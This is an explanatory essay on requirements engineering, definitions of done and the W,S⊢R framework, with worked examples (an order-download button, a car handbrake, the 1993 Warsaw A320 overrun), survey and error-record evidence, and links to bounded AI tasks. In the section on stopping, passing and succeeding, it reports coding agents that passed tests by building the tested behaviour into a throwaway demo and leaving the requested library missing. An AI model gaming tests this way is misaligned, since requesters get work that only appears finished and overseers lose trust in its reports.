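# Requirements engineering and definitions of done as precedent for bounded AI tasks

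## What does it mean to say when a piece of software work is finished?

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that deals with what a program should do. Its practitioners find out what people need, write it down, and keep the record accurate as the program and its surroundings change. An international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Life cycle processes — Requirements engineering* (2018), sets out the processes to follow and the documents to produce. The standards bodies confirmed it as current in April 2025.

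When one person asks for software and another builds it, they have to agree at some point that the work is finished. A *completion condition* is any stated test of whether a delegated task is finished. It could be a checklist, a set of automated tests or a mathematical proof, and programmers have decades of experience with each. People now give the same kinds of request to *AI agents*, which also have to stop at some point. These agents are AI models that carry out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as editing files or running commands.

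### A button for downloading orders

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks for "a button that lets customers download their orders". Most people would say they understand this, and a competent programmer could have something working by the evening. But the request leaves at least six questions open:

- Which orders? The customer may want everything they have ever bought, or only last year's purchases. An order that has not shipped yet may or may not count.
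- What file format? A customer checking a delivery wants a page to read. A customer doing their accounts wants a spreadsheet.
- What about cancelled items? If the file leaves them out, it may not match the customer's bank statement. If it lists them at full price, the total is too high.
- Which time zone? An order that a customer in Lisbon places just after midnight on 1 January falls in the previous year by a clock in Chicago, which matters if the file is for a tax return.
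- How large can an account get? Twelve orders take a moment to export. A café that has reordered every day for ten years has more than 3,500, and the web page may give up before the file is ready.
- Whose data? If several employees share a company account, each of them may be able to download what the others bought, home delivery addresses included.

The owner could answer some of these questions on the spot, but has probably never thought about the time zone, and the one about shared accounts may need a lawyer. The code will do something in each case, so a programmer who doesn't ask is still making the choice.

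*SWEBOK Guide V4.0* (2024), the IEEE Computer Society's survey of generally accepted knowledge in software engineering, lists two main problems with requirements in real projects, and the download button example has both. One is incompleteness, where nobody has told the engineers about some of the needs, as with the café. The other is ambiguity, where a statement has several readings and only one is right, as with "their orders" on a shared account. Each requirement leads to many design decisions, and each of those leads to many decisions about code and tests, so a mistake in the requirements that nobody catches early can mean redoing all of them.

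### Some vocabulary

Software people use "requirement" loosely. The formal definition in *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* covers a condition a user needs to solve a problem, a capability a system must have to satisfy a contract or standard, and the document that records either one. It helps to have a separate word for each.

A *requirement*, in the narrow sense, is a condition that people want to be true in the world once the system is in use. For the shop, it might be that customers can give their accountants a full record of what they bought without phoning anyone. A *specification* describes what the system must do at its boundary with the world, in terms of what it can detect or control. For the shop, it might be that when a logged-in customer presses the button, the server sends a file with one row per item ordered from that account. The specification leaves out accountants because the server can't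 detect them.

An *acceptance criterion* is a pass-or-fail condition that one piece of work must meet. Teams often write these in a "given, when, then" pattern. For example, given an account with three single-item orders, one of them cancelled, when the customer presses the button, then the file has three rows and one is labelled "cancelled". Many acceptance criteria become part of a *test suite*, a collection of automated checks that programmers run against the code.

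Some teams use acceptance test-driven development. As *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* describes it, programmers and business experts agree on a set of test cases before anyone writes the code, and the work counts as complete when all of them pass. In the standard example, if a cash machine customer has $500 in the account and requests $100, the machine must dispense $100, leave a balance of $400 and return the card. Test language this precise addresses ambiguity but not, by itself, incompleteness, because people don't write tests for cases they haven't thought of.

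A *definition of done* is a team's standing checklist, which every piece of work must meet before it counts as complete. The term is central to Scrum, a widely used way of organising a team's work into short cycles. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) defines it as a formal description of the state of the product when it meets the required quality measures. Teams cannot release an item that falls short and must return it to the list of pending work. The shop's programmers might require that a colleague has read the code, that the whole test suite passes and that the help page is up to date. None of these checks is specific to orders, so the team also needs acceptance criteria.

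### What requirements engineers do

*SWEBOK Guide V4.0* divides requirements work into five activities: elicitation, analysis, specification, validation and management. The first four amount to "reaching an agreement on what software is to be constructed", and management is "maintaining that agreement over time".

Elicitation means getting candidate requirements out of people and documents. For the download button, an engineer would talk to the owner, customers, phone support staff, and whoever looks after privacy law. Anyone whom a successful project would harm is also worth consulting. Interviews often aren't enough. Users may have trouble describing their tasks or leave important things unsaid, so engineers also watch people work, do the job themselves for a while, or read the fault reports for the old system. An hour beside the shop's support desk might show that nearly every caller wants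 last year's purchases for a tax return.

Analysis means working out what these raw statements imply and whether they fit together. The request for a button is worth questioning because the owner asked for a solution without stating the problem. One technique is to keep asking why something is a requirement until the answer is that the person's problem would remain unsolved without it. Here, the owner wants a button because customers keep asking for copies of their orders, and they ask because their accountants want the copies every January. An automatic yearly email may therefore be at least as good as a button.

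Engineers also check that each requirement has only one reading, that someone can demonstrate whether the software complies, and that the client is willing to pay for it. They look for conflicts between requirements, such as when support staff want full addresses in the file and the privacy officer wants none. *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* advises engineers to take most such conflicts back to the people who disagree instead of settling them on their own.

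Specification is the activity of recording the results. The record can be anything from ordinary sentences to mathematical notation, and practitioners argue about whether to write requirements down at all. The best reason to do so is to tell the people who maintain the software years later what its developers intended it to do. Running the code shows only what it does, and a defect is a difference between that and what the developers intended. If an export leaves out cancelled items and no record of the decision exists, a new programmer can't tell whether to fix it.

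Verification checks that the finished work meets its specification, while validation checks that both serve the real need. Engineers validate requirements by holding reviews, simulating the system on paper or building prototypes. If the shop were shown a mock-up file with ten rows, someone would probably ask about cancelled items within minutes.

Management deals with changes to the requirements. In a formal process, someone requests a change, someone may study its costs and benefits, and a named person or group accepts, rejects or defers it and tells everyone affected. Whoever accepts a change also accepts its effects on the schedule, budget or other work. Management also includes deleting requirements that aren't worth their cost. Teams rarely complete all five activities in one pass, so the completion condition can change during the work.

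### Why this matters for AI

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed thinking of advanced AI as systems that provide services. A service is a task performed for a client, and services are typically "optimized to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Much early writing about advanced AI instead imagined a single agent pursuing some goal indefinitely. Such an agent would have reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any long-term goal.

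Drexler argues that gathering resources for the long run is wasted effort when a task ends soon. A translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the sentence in front of it, however capable it becomes, so pressure towards efficiency should remove any tendency to gather resources. Drexler adds that strong optimisation reduces unwanted effects if the objective is limited in space, time and scope and also penalises resource use and side effects. He also makes the bold claim that essentially all practical tasks either have natural bounds on their scope and duration or could be given bounds.

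Drexler also says that this model fits the way software engineers already work. They break a large function into smaller ones, define each by what it provides and how other components call it, and keep that definition separate from the code inside. Ordinary development objectives already limit purpose, scope of action, resources and side effects. A system for studying cancer, for instance, would run experiments in particular laboratories. The model does not require a formal specification for every task. Drexler expects developers to use language understanding, models that predict what people approve of, and questions to humans when the system is unsure.

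A *bounded task* has limits on its result, time, resources and scope, after which the system stops. A clock can limit time, a spending cap can limit resources, and access permissions can do much to limit scope, but none of these can detect when the result has been achieved. That takes a completion condition, and "customers can download their orders" is a poor one until somebody has answered the six questions. With a poor completion condition, the clock will still stop the agent, but the owner gets whatever exists at that moment. A bounded task by definition needs some way to recognise its result, whether or not the record of human software projects carries over to AI.

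### Stopping, passing and succeeding

"Done" can mean three things. An agent *stops* when it takes no further action, for whatever reason. Work *passes* when it meets a stated check, and *succeeds* when the requester has what they needed. The agent building the download button stops when it reports back or runs out of budget. Its work passes if the test suite shows no failures. The work succeeds if customers get records in January that their accountants can use, which nobody can observe on the day the agent stops.

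In *CodeActionBench* (2026), AI agents write code to make robots handle objects, and they can stop without completing the task. An agent can end an attempt by calling a function named "done", along with a report and a claim about whether it succeeded. A separate verifier, whose verdict the agents cannot see, judges the outcome. Agents are told to make this call when the task is complete or when they cannot proceed, so the call alone doesn't show whether they finished or gave up. Across three configurations, agents ended 72, 63 and 54 of their 75 attempts this way. A run that reaches its budget limit stops without a final judgement from the agent.

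Agents can also keep working after their code passes the tests. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied about 6,000 runs of eight openly available models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix issues in real software projects. Its notation separates stopping from passing. Let $\pi_k$ be the agent's patch (its set of changes to the code) after command $k$, and let $Q(\pi_k)$ be 1 if that patch passes tests hidden from the agent, and 0 otherwise. Stopping means choosing the step $\tau$ at which the run ends, and $Q(\pi_\tau)$ is whether the patch at that step passes. The notation has no symbol for success in the requester's sense.

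After the project's own tests first passed, one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, ran another 18 commands, mostly to run more tests, write new test scripts and clean up. In one of the two setups, this extra work accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80–87% of them the agent then submitted the patch it already had. The extra work is sometimes useful because a late change can repair a faulty patch, though it can also break a good one. A patch that passes the tests the agent ran may still fail the hidden tests, so "it passes" means little unless we know which check it passed.

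Software can fail a test and still be useful. If the test requires a file to be ready within two seconds and it takes 2.3, few customers will mind. *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* notes that such numerical targets are usually arbitrary, and that software which misses one typically still has value, though less than the client expected.

The opposite case, where work passes the tests without succeeding, is more worrying for anyone who delegates by test suite. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes coding agents that were supposed to deliver a software library, meaning code for other programs to use. When the agents had access to the tests, they passed them by putting the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demonstration program, and left the library unused or missing. Without access to the tests, they built too little of the library. In the shop, the equivalent would be a test page that produces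 a perfect file while the button on the real site does nothing.

Less blatant cases seem to be common. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the benchmark's tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, does not present this as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. Human contributors normally get comments and a chance to revise, but these agents got neither. The figure therefore describes first attempts, by models that date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and are now at least a year old.

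## Can software meet its specification and still be wrong?

Software can do exactly what its specification describes and still fail the people who asked for it. Engineers therefore separate verification, which checks the software against its specification ("Are we building the product right?"), from validation, which checks whether it meets those people's needs ("Are we building the right product?"). Teaching slides from Harvey Mudd College somewhat tentatively credit this wording to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who wrote *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984) for the first issue of *IEEE Software*.

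According to course notes from Brigham Young University, a team can verify each stage of its work against the previous one "even if you're building the wrong product". If a shop owner's specification calls for a file of this year's orders, and that is what it contains, the file passes verification. But a customer who needs last year's orders for a tax return still has nothing to send to the accountant.

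Boehm's questions don't identify which mistake made a product wrong. The owner may have wanted the wrong thing. The owner may have wanted the right thing, but somebody drew the wrong conclusion about what the software had to do. Or everyone may have reasoned well from a false belief about the customers. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated these cases in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997).

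### From the machine to the world

Another paper from the same year, *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), uses the example of a lift. The customer wants the lift to come when someone presses the button. The program can only switch a motor on or off, set the motor's direction and read a sensor at each floor. Whether this brings the lift to the right place depends on how the lift behaves. In Jackson's example, the sensor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the program cuts the motor as soon as the sensor turns on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is fine. If the car coasts 12 inches instead, the same program leaves it nearly four inches too high.

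Facts like the coasting distance are *domain assumptions*: things taken to be true of the world whether or not anyone builds the system. With $W$ for the domain assumptions, $S$ for the specification and $R$ for the requirement, the condition that has to hold is

$$W, S \vdash R$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "entails". Someone who knows only $W$ and $S$ must be able to deduce $R$. If the argument is sound, a program that meets $S$ will make $R$ true in a world where $W$ is true. Zave says the framework can also be used to determine exactly when requirements engineering is complete.

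The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on the "Four dark corners" paper, puts domain assumptions in the indicative mood, like "the car coasts 8 inches", and requirements and specifications in the optative, the mood of wishes. People can negotiate over wishes, but they can't change a coasting distance by negotiating. The domain assumptions $W$ and the specification $S$ also have to be consistent with each other. In standard logic, contradictory premises entail everything, so a careless list of assumptions can "prove" any requirement.

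Jackson points out that a specification lets programmers do their job without knowing about the environment or the customer's requirement. But a programmer who has seen only the specification $S$ can't notice that $W$, the assumptions about the environment, is false. The same is true of an AI agent whose only instructions are to make a test suite pass.

### The handbrake and the air conditioner

van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, gives an example in which the program is correct and the argument around it isn't. A car is to release its handbrake automatically when the driver wants to start. No sensor can detect what a driver wants, so the controller uses motor speed instead. Slightly condensed, the argument runs:

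1. The driver presses the accelerator exactly when the driver wants to start. ($W$)
2. The motor speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator. ($W$)
3. The sensor reads "up" exactly when the motor speeds up. ($W$)
4. The controller sends "off" exactly when the sensor reads "up". ($S$)
5. The handbrake releases exactly when the controller sends "off". ($W$)

It follows that the handbrake releases exactly when the driver wants to start, which is $R$. The logic is valid, but line 2 is false, because the air conditioner also makes the motor speed up. On a hot day, a driver who parks on a slope and turns on the air conditioner may find the car rolling away. The program has no bug, since the sensor gave a correct reading and the controller sent the signal that line 4 requires.

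Line 2 is correct that pressing the accelerator speeds up the motor, so the brake releases for a driver who wants to start, and a test of that case will pass. But line 2 is wrong that nothing else speeds up the motor. To catch this error, somebody has to think of testing a case where the motor speeds up when the driver does not want to start.

One of van Lamsweerde's fixes is to release the brake when the motor speeds up and the air conditioner is off. Taken literally, this means a driver with the air conditioner on could never release the brake, so the rule needs some care. Another fix is to ignore motor speed and have the driver press a button or speak a command. This replaces lines 1 and 2 with the assumption that drivers press the button when they want to start, which is much easier to believe.

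### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes how the aircraft detected whether it had landed.

An A320 slows down with its wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers, which are wing panels that destroy lift. Using the reversers or ground spoilers in the air would be dangerous, so the aircraft's logic locked them until it was on the ground. The aircraft could not sense this directly. The reversers unlocked only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed enough to register a load, which took at least 6,300 kg on each leg. The spoilers unlocked on the same signal, or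 when the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The crew could not override either lock.

In the argument for the reversers, $R$ is that the crew can use reverse thrust exactly when the aircraft is on the runway. $S$ is that the reversers unlock exactly when both legs register a load. $W$ must connect the two by stating that both legs register a load exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.

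The crew had heard warnings of windshear (sudden changes in the wind) and flew faster than normal, as their airline's manual allowed. They banked to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right leg touched down first. *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) estimates that when the nosewheel came down, the wheels carried about 9 of the aircraft's 59 tonnes, with the wings still supporting the rest. In the 9 seconds before the left leg also registered a load, the aircraft covered about 750 metres of the 2,800-metre runway. The spoilers and reversers then deployed as designed. $W$ was false for those 9 seconds, but the logic satisfied $S$ throughout.

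Textbook versions simplify this. Van Lamsweerde and *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) both locate the error in the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. The assumption fails when tyres aquaplane, or slide on a film of water. Leyman thinks the tyres aquaplaned throughout, which would have kept the spoilers' wheel-speed condition from being met. But in the commission's description the reversers didn't depend on wheel rotation, so correcting only the textbook assumption would have left them locked.

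The false assumption was only one factor in the accident. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, and listed the locking logic and gaps in the operations manual as contributing factors. Leyman calculated that, with nothing else changed, a lock needing only one main leg and the nosewheel would have stopped the aircraft 2,745 metres along the runway, leaving little room to spare. Keeping to the airline's limits on speed and tailwind would have stopped it at 2,225 metres.

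Leyman also found that the existing logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots, and Lufthansa's allowed 20. This aircraft crossed the start of the landing zone nearly 30 knots fast. So whether $W$ was true depended partly on a manual the airline could write itself, and Lufthansa's limit cut the safety margin from 8 knots to 3.

### Four questions for a delegated task

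The formula can let people down in four places, and each gives a question to ask about any delegated task:

- Does the output meet $S$?
- Do $W$ and $S$ together give $R$?
- Is $W$ true?
- Is $R$ what people want?

Boehm's verification question is the one about meeting $S$. "Are we building the right product?" covers the rest.

The easiest check to automate is whether the output meets the specification, $S$. A specification deals with things the machine can sense or control, and as Jackson notes, nobody argues about whether a user pressed a particular key. The check gets harder when the system is a trained AI model. Godfrey and colleagues observe that $S$ is then informal too, so checks may give a success rate instead of a yes or no.

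Whether $W$ and $S$ give $R$ is a question about reasoning. If all three are written in formal logic, a proof checker can settle it. More often they are in English, and a careful reader or a language model has to look for gaps. Godfrey and colleagues list three repairs for an argument that fails: strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain assumptions, or weaken the requirement. Strengthening the assumptions is tempting because it takes no effort. Adding the assumption "nobody runs the air conditioner while parked" makes the handbrake argument sound again on paper, but it doesn't stop the car from rolling.

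No proof can establish that $W$ is true. Godfrey and colleagues distinguish proving things *about* a model of the world, which is mathematics, from showing that the model is correct, which takes evidence. Sensors and records can supply a lot of that evidence once somebody has stated the assumption. To find weak assumptions, van Lamsweerde supposes that each one is false and works backwards to what could make it so, until domain experts can judge how likely and how serious each cause is. A mechanic asked what could speed up a motor with nobody on the pedal would quickly mention the air conditioner, and a current language model probably would too. General knowledge helps less with an assumption about a particular office and its records, which somebody has to check on site.

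People have to judge for themselves whether $R$ is what they want. Software can collect their answers and point out contradictions, but it has no independent source to check the answers against.

### Reminding patients of their appointments

Suppose a hospital clinic asks an AI agent to remind patients of their appointments. The requirement $R$ is that every patient knows about next week's appointment early enough to come or cancel. The specification $S$ is that the agent sends one text message to the number on file for each entry in the booking system, at least 48 hours before the appointment. The assumptions $W$ include that the booking system lists every appointment and that the number on file reaches the patient.

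A short script can check $S$ by comparing the message log with the bookings, provided the log records the right thing. Jackson describes how, in the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, a control panel showed an open valve as shut. The indicator reflected the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, not the valve's position. Similarly, "sent" in a message log may mean only that the phone network accepted the text.

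$W$ and $S$ together do not guarantee $R$. If a doctor moves Thursday's appointments to Wednesday after the messages have gone out, the agent has met $S$, but patients turn up on the wrong day. A language model could spot this problem from the three descriptions alone. The clinic could then add a second message to $S$, or add to $W$ the assumption that appointments never move, which any receptionist would know is false.

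The receptionist may also know that some older patients gave a landline number and that teenagers' files often list a parent's mobile. Delivery receipts would identify many of the landlines but not the parents' phones, because those messages do arrive.

The requirement $R$ may not match what people want. A patient who shares a phone may not want a text that names the department. The managers may care more about filling empty slots than about informing patients, and then a waiting list might serve them better than reminders. Somebody at the clinic has to decide between these aims, and the agent's message log is irrelevant to that decision.

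### Testing the assumptions

Much of this validation can become verification. The Brigham Young University notes list prototypes, frequent versions for users to try, usability tests and trial releases as validation activities. Each can produce a result a program can check. The car maker could log every brake release in a road trial and flag those that happened without the driver pressing the accelerator. The clinic could send reminders to 200 patients, then phone them to ask when their appointment is.

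Monitoring can continue after release. Godfrey and colleagues advise asking, for each domain assumption, whether the system should detect and handle its failure, given how likely and how serious that failure would be. For traffic lights where power cuts are frequent, a backup battery could flash red in every direction so that drivers treat the junction as a four-way stop. This moves an assumption about the world ($W$) into the specification ($S$), where engineers can test it.

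A trial is a good way to test any assumption that somebody has thought of, provided a failure does little harm. It may miss other assumptions because the conditions that would expose them don't occur. For example, drivers won't use much air conditioning in a road trial in January. *Software Verification and Validation* (Wallace and Fujii, 1989) recommends checkers who have a fresh view of the solution and understand the technical problem well enough to judge it. An agent that checks its own work lacks the fresh view, and a separate checker that has seen only the specification lacks the understanding. Monitoring software in use finds some faults only after they have done damage, which is tolerable for a misdirected text message but not for a failed landing.

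The checks also depend on assumptions. Godfrey and colleagues imagine a junction that doesn't rely on drivers obeying traffic lights, because steel walls pop up on red and the cars are controlled by radio. The junction would then depend on the walls, the radio and the power supply working. The clinic's phone survey also assumes that the person who answers is the patient.

A trial also takes place before the world has adjusted to the system. Jackson notes that a new system usually changes its environment, and that changes in people's habits are hard to predict. Patients who get used to reminder texts may stop writing their appointments down, and texts that fail to arrive will then cause more missed appointments than they did in the trial.

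## How often do software requirements fail, and in what ways?

The handbrake and the Warsaw landing show how requirements can fail, but not how often they do. Researchers have tried to find out by surveying practitioners and studying reports of software errors. Neither method gives a failure rate, which would require counting all the requirements on a project, including those that caused no trouble.

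### What practitioners report

NaPiRE ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering") is a series of international surveys that began in 2012. Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016) report the second round, which collected data in 2014 and 2015, in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*. They invited one person per company, or one per business unit in some large companies, and 228 organisations in 10 countries completed the questionnaire. Respondents picked the five most critical problems from a list of 21, then marked any of those they considered a major cause of project failure.

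These are seven of the ten problems they named most often:

| Problem | Organisations that named it | Of those, how many blamed it for project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 (39%) |
| Communication flaws between team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 (48%) |
| Moving targets (changing goals, processes or requirements) | 76 (33%) | 39 (51%) |
| Underspecified requirements that are too abstract | 76 (33%) | 28 (37%) |
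| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 24 (33%) |
| Insufficient support by the customer | 45 (20%) | 24 (53%) |
| Inconsistent requirements | 44 (19%) | 15 (34%) |

The 48% means that nearly half the respondents put incomplete requirements among their five worst problems, not that 48% of requirements were incomplete or that 48% of projects suffered from them. Someone who picked five of the 21 problems at random would name any given one 24% of the time, so respondents named incompleteness about twice as often as chance would predict, and inconsistency slightly less often than chance would predict.

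Respondents who named moving targets blamed them for failure more often than respondents who named incompleteness blamed incompleteness. Méndez Fernández (2017), in *Supporting Requirements Engineering Research that Industry Needs*, ranks moving targets first by failure ratio, although insufficient customer support is slightly ahead when the ratio is calculated from the published counts. I wouldn't rely on this ranking, because with groups of this size, even the 12-point gap between moving targets and incompleteness could be due to chance.

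The answers also depend on who gave them. Nearly a third of the completed questionnaires came from Brazil. Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues (2016) report in *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* that the Brazilian team invited 334 organisations, most of which had been through a national scheme for improving software processes, and got 74 complete responses. Of the 71 Brazilian respondents who gave a valid role, 32 were project managers and only 4 were developers. Project managers may find it easier to blame a customer for changing the goal than their own team for overlooking a need. Still, respondents across the whole survey did blame their own side. The causes they gave most often for incomplete requirements were weak qualifications and lack of experience among the people doing the requirements work.

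Incomplete requirements also ranked well ahead of every other problem in the first round, which covered 58 companies in Germany. A third round was starting in 25 countries when Méndez Fernández wrote in 2017.

In a rough comparison from the survey, agile and plan-driven organisations named incomplete requirements about equally often. Agile teams, such as those using Scrum, expect requirements to change, while plan-driven teams settle most of them first. The published counts add up to 44 of 91 agile organisations (48%) and 23 of 45 plan-driven ones (51%).

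The survey's results on moving targets are mixed. The problem was not among the top five for small and medium-sized agile organisations, which Méndez Fernández and colleagues take as support for the idea that agile methods help teams adapt. But 44% of large agile organisations named it, against 27% of large plan-driven ones. The researchers suggest that large companies run longer and more complex projects, but that doesn't explain why large plan-driven companies named the problem less often. Perhaps companies with unstable requirements are more likely to adopt agile methods. The companies also reported their own methods, and one that says it uses Scrum may be doing something else.

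### The CHAOS reports

A much more famous survey reported worse results. In 1994 the Standish Group, a research and consulting firm, published the first of its CHAOS reports on software projects. According to Burkin's (2023) *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering*, the firm surveyed 365 IT executives about 8,380 applications. Only 16.2% of projects finished on time, on budget and with every specified feature. Another 52.7% were "challenged", meaning late, over budget and short of features, and companies cancelled the remaining 31.1%. For challenged projects, the executives most often blamed lack of user input, incomplete requirements and changing requirements.

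Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold found that the report's cost overruns were much higher than those in other studies of the period. They also argued that Standish chose and questioned its respondents in a way that probably over-represented troubled projects. Saravanos (2025), in *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model*, relays the more direct charge that Standish had asked executives to share stories of failure. The size of the overrun is also unclear from later accounts. Burkin gives the average cost once as 189% of the estimate and once as an overrun of 189%, which would make the cost nearly three times the estimate.

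Eveleens and Verhoef object to the definition of success, which measures only how closely a project matched its first estimates. Suppose one manager estimates ten months and takes eleven, while another pads the same estimate to fifteen months and takes fourteen. The slower project does better by this definition. A team that drops a feature because the customer no longer wants it also scores lower. So the 16.2% is weak evidence of how many customers got what they needed.

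Burkin accepts that the percentages are unreliable but argues that later studies, including NaPiRE, support the finding that requirements are a leading cause of trouble. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both surveys asked practitioners to explain what went wrong, and NaPiRE took its list of 21 problems from earlier studies. Practitioners also have many explanations to choose from. *Success and Failure in Software Engineering* (Tamburri, Palomba and Kazman, 2020) reviewed 89 studies and extracted 561 factors that researchers had linked to project success or failure.

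### What error records show

Error reports depend less on memory, since engineers write them when a fault turns up. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined errors found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. The sample was the 87 Voyager errors and 122 Galileo errors that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each one, Lutz identified the fault in the program, the human mistake that caused it, and the weakness in the development process that made the mistake more likely.

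In about half of these errors (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo), the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. In others, it omitted an operation, often a check on whether incoming data was reasonable, or used a wrong value in a condition or limit. The main human mistake behind all of these was failing to recognise or understand the requirements. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half the safety-related errors of this kind.

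Faults at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between development teams and other groups, such as systems engineers, and seldom from poor communication within a team. Programmers often lacked documentation of how the hardware behaved, so they worked from false assumptions about it. Lutz also found that safety-related errors tended to start with inadequate requirements, while less dangerous errors more often started in design.

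The pattern also appears outside spacecraft. *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (1991) traced about 700 errors in four commercial measurement and control products and identified four main mechanisms. Two involved misunderstood interface specifications, and two involved misunderstandings of what the system or a module should do.

Lutz and Mikulski (2004) studied later missions in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*. In testing of the Mars Exploration Rovers, engineers fixed 218 anomalies by changing the flight software, and 46 of these (21%) involved missing or incomplete requirements. So did 11 of 44 critical anomalies (25%) on seven spacecraft already in flight. These shares are lower than Lutz's "nearly half" partly because they cover all the anomalies that led to a change in the flight software, while Lutz's figure covers only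 errors in recognising requirements.

Four of the 11 in-flight cases were responses to failing or degraded hardware, such as a damaged solar array that couldn't deploy properly. The other seven involved unusual events. In one, a cloud of debris temporarily blinded a spacecraft, making it hard to work out its position. The study counts all of these requirements as discoveries, though it's debatable whether anyone should have thought of them before launch.

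Lutz and Mikulski also found reports in which someone had misunderstood software that was working correctly. One tester expected a unit that was switched off to reject commands, but it carried them out when it next started up, as the specification required. The engineers closed 64 test reports without fixing anything, and in 26 of them the same confusion could have recurred in flight. A tester's surprise is therefore useful even when the software has no defect.

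NASA (2023) compiled 55 high-impact software failures from aerospace history and attributed 40% of them to absent code. That category includes missing requirements, missing capabilities and an inability to handle unanticipated situations, so missing requirements alone may account for well below 40%.

All of these studies use recorded errors, but the causes are the investigators' judgement. The records also leave out errors that nobody noticed. The studies are good evidence that missing and misunderstood requirements cause a substantial share of serious faults in systems that control hardware, but they can't be used to estimate that share for an online shop.

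### Does it cost more to fix a mistake late?

Boehm reported in the 1970s and 1980s that a requirements error becomes much more expensive to fix the later it is found. Boehm and Victor Basili later estimated that repairs after delivery often cost about 100 times as much as repairs during requirements and design, though closer to 5 times as much for small, non-critical systems. This pattern is plausible because much of the later work builds on each requirement.

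In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tried to trace the evidence that issues become harder to resolve the longer they are left. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related work. They found nine sources based on real project data, including four that Boehm had used, but in many cases they could no longer obtain the underlying data. One 2004 report listed nine references as studies of the effect, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and several of the others used invented examples.

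Surveyed engineers nevertheless believed strongly in the effect. When Menzies and colleagues asked software engineers to rate 11 supposed laws of their field, they gave the highest rating to the claim that requirements errors cost the most to fix in production. Only 16 engineers rated that claim.

The researchers then measured repair times in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, using logs that developers kept as they worked. They divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it removed. This can exaggerate the cost of defects found in slow tests, so if anything it should make late repairs look worse. For errors introduced in the requirements phase, the times were:

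| Where the team removed the error | Median time | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Design inspection | 9 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Unit test | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Integration test | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| System test | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

The statistical tests showed no significant difference between these stages, and Menzies and colleagues conclude that they found no evidence for the effect. The table does show times two or three times as long in the last two stages. For projects like these, the data rule out a rise of 40 or 100 times before delivery.

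These projects were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months. Boehm and Basili's 5 to 1 is therefore the fairer comparison, and a factor of two or three isn't far from it. All the teams also used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews that came from the employer of two of the paper's four authors. The median of 13 minutes suggests that many of these errors were small slips in a document. A missing requirement that forces a redesign would take much longer.

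The biggest gap is that the data stop at delivery, while the 100 to 1 ratio is about repairs after delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply, correctly, that the older studies already showed huge increases in repair costs before delivery, but those studies included large systems from the 1970s. Nobody in this dispute has measured modern repair costs after release in a way that others can check.

Burkin expects the increase to be largest when an error has become part of a system's architecture, contracts or stored data, but says this is a judgement. It seems right for the shop's download button. If a reviewer notices that the export uses the wrong time zone, the fix takes minutes. Once a thousand customers have sent the file to their accountants, the code change takes no longer, but somebody also has to tell the customers.

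### Five kinds of failure

The surveys and error studies use different categories, but most of the failures they describe fall into five kinds. The examples again come from the online shop.

| Kind | What has gone wrong | Example | How someone might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody recorded a need | No one mentioned accounts with thousands of orders | Watching real use, or asking about unusual cases |
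| Ambiguous | The wording has several readings, and the choice matters | "Their orders" on a shared company account | Asking two people what it means |
| Wrong | The wording is clear, but following it won't serve the need | The file covers this year, and customers need last year | Showing the result to the people who will use it |
| Conflicting | No system can meet two requirements at once | Support staff want full addresses in the file, and the privacy officer wants none | Comparing the requirements with each other |
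| Changed | The requirement was right once and no longer is | Accountants start asking for a different file format | Asking again later |

An *underspecified* instruction leaves open choices that the requester cares about, so it may have missing requirements, ambiguous ones or both. Poor communication can cause any of the five, so it isn't on the list.

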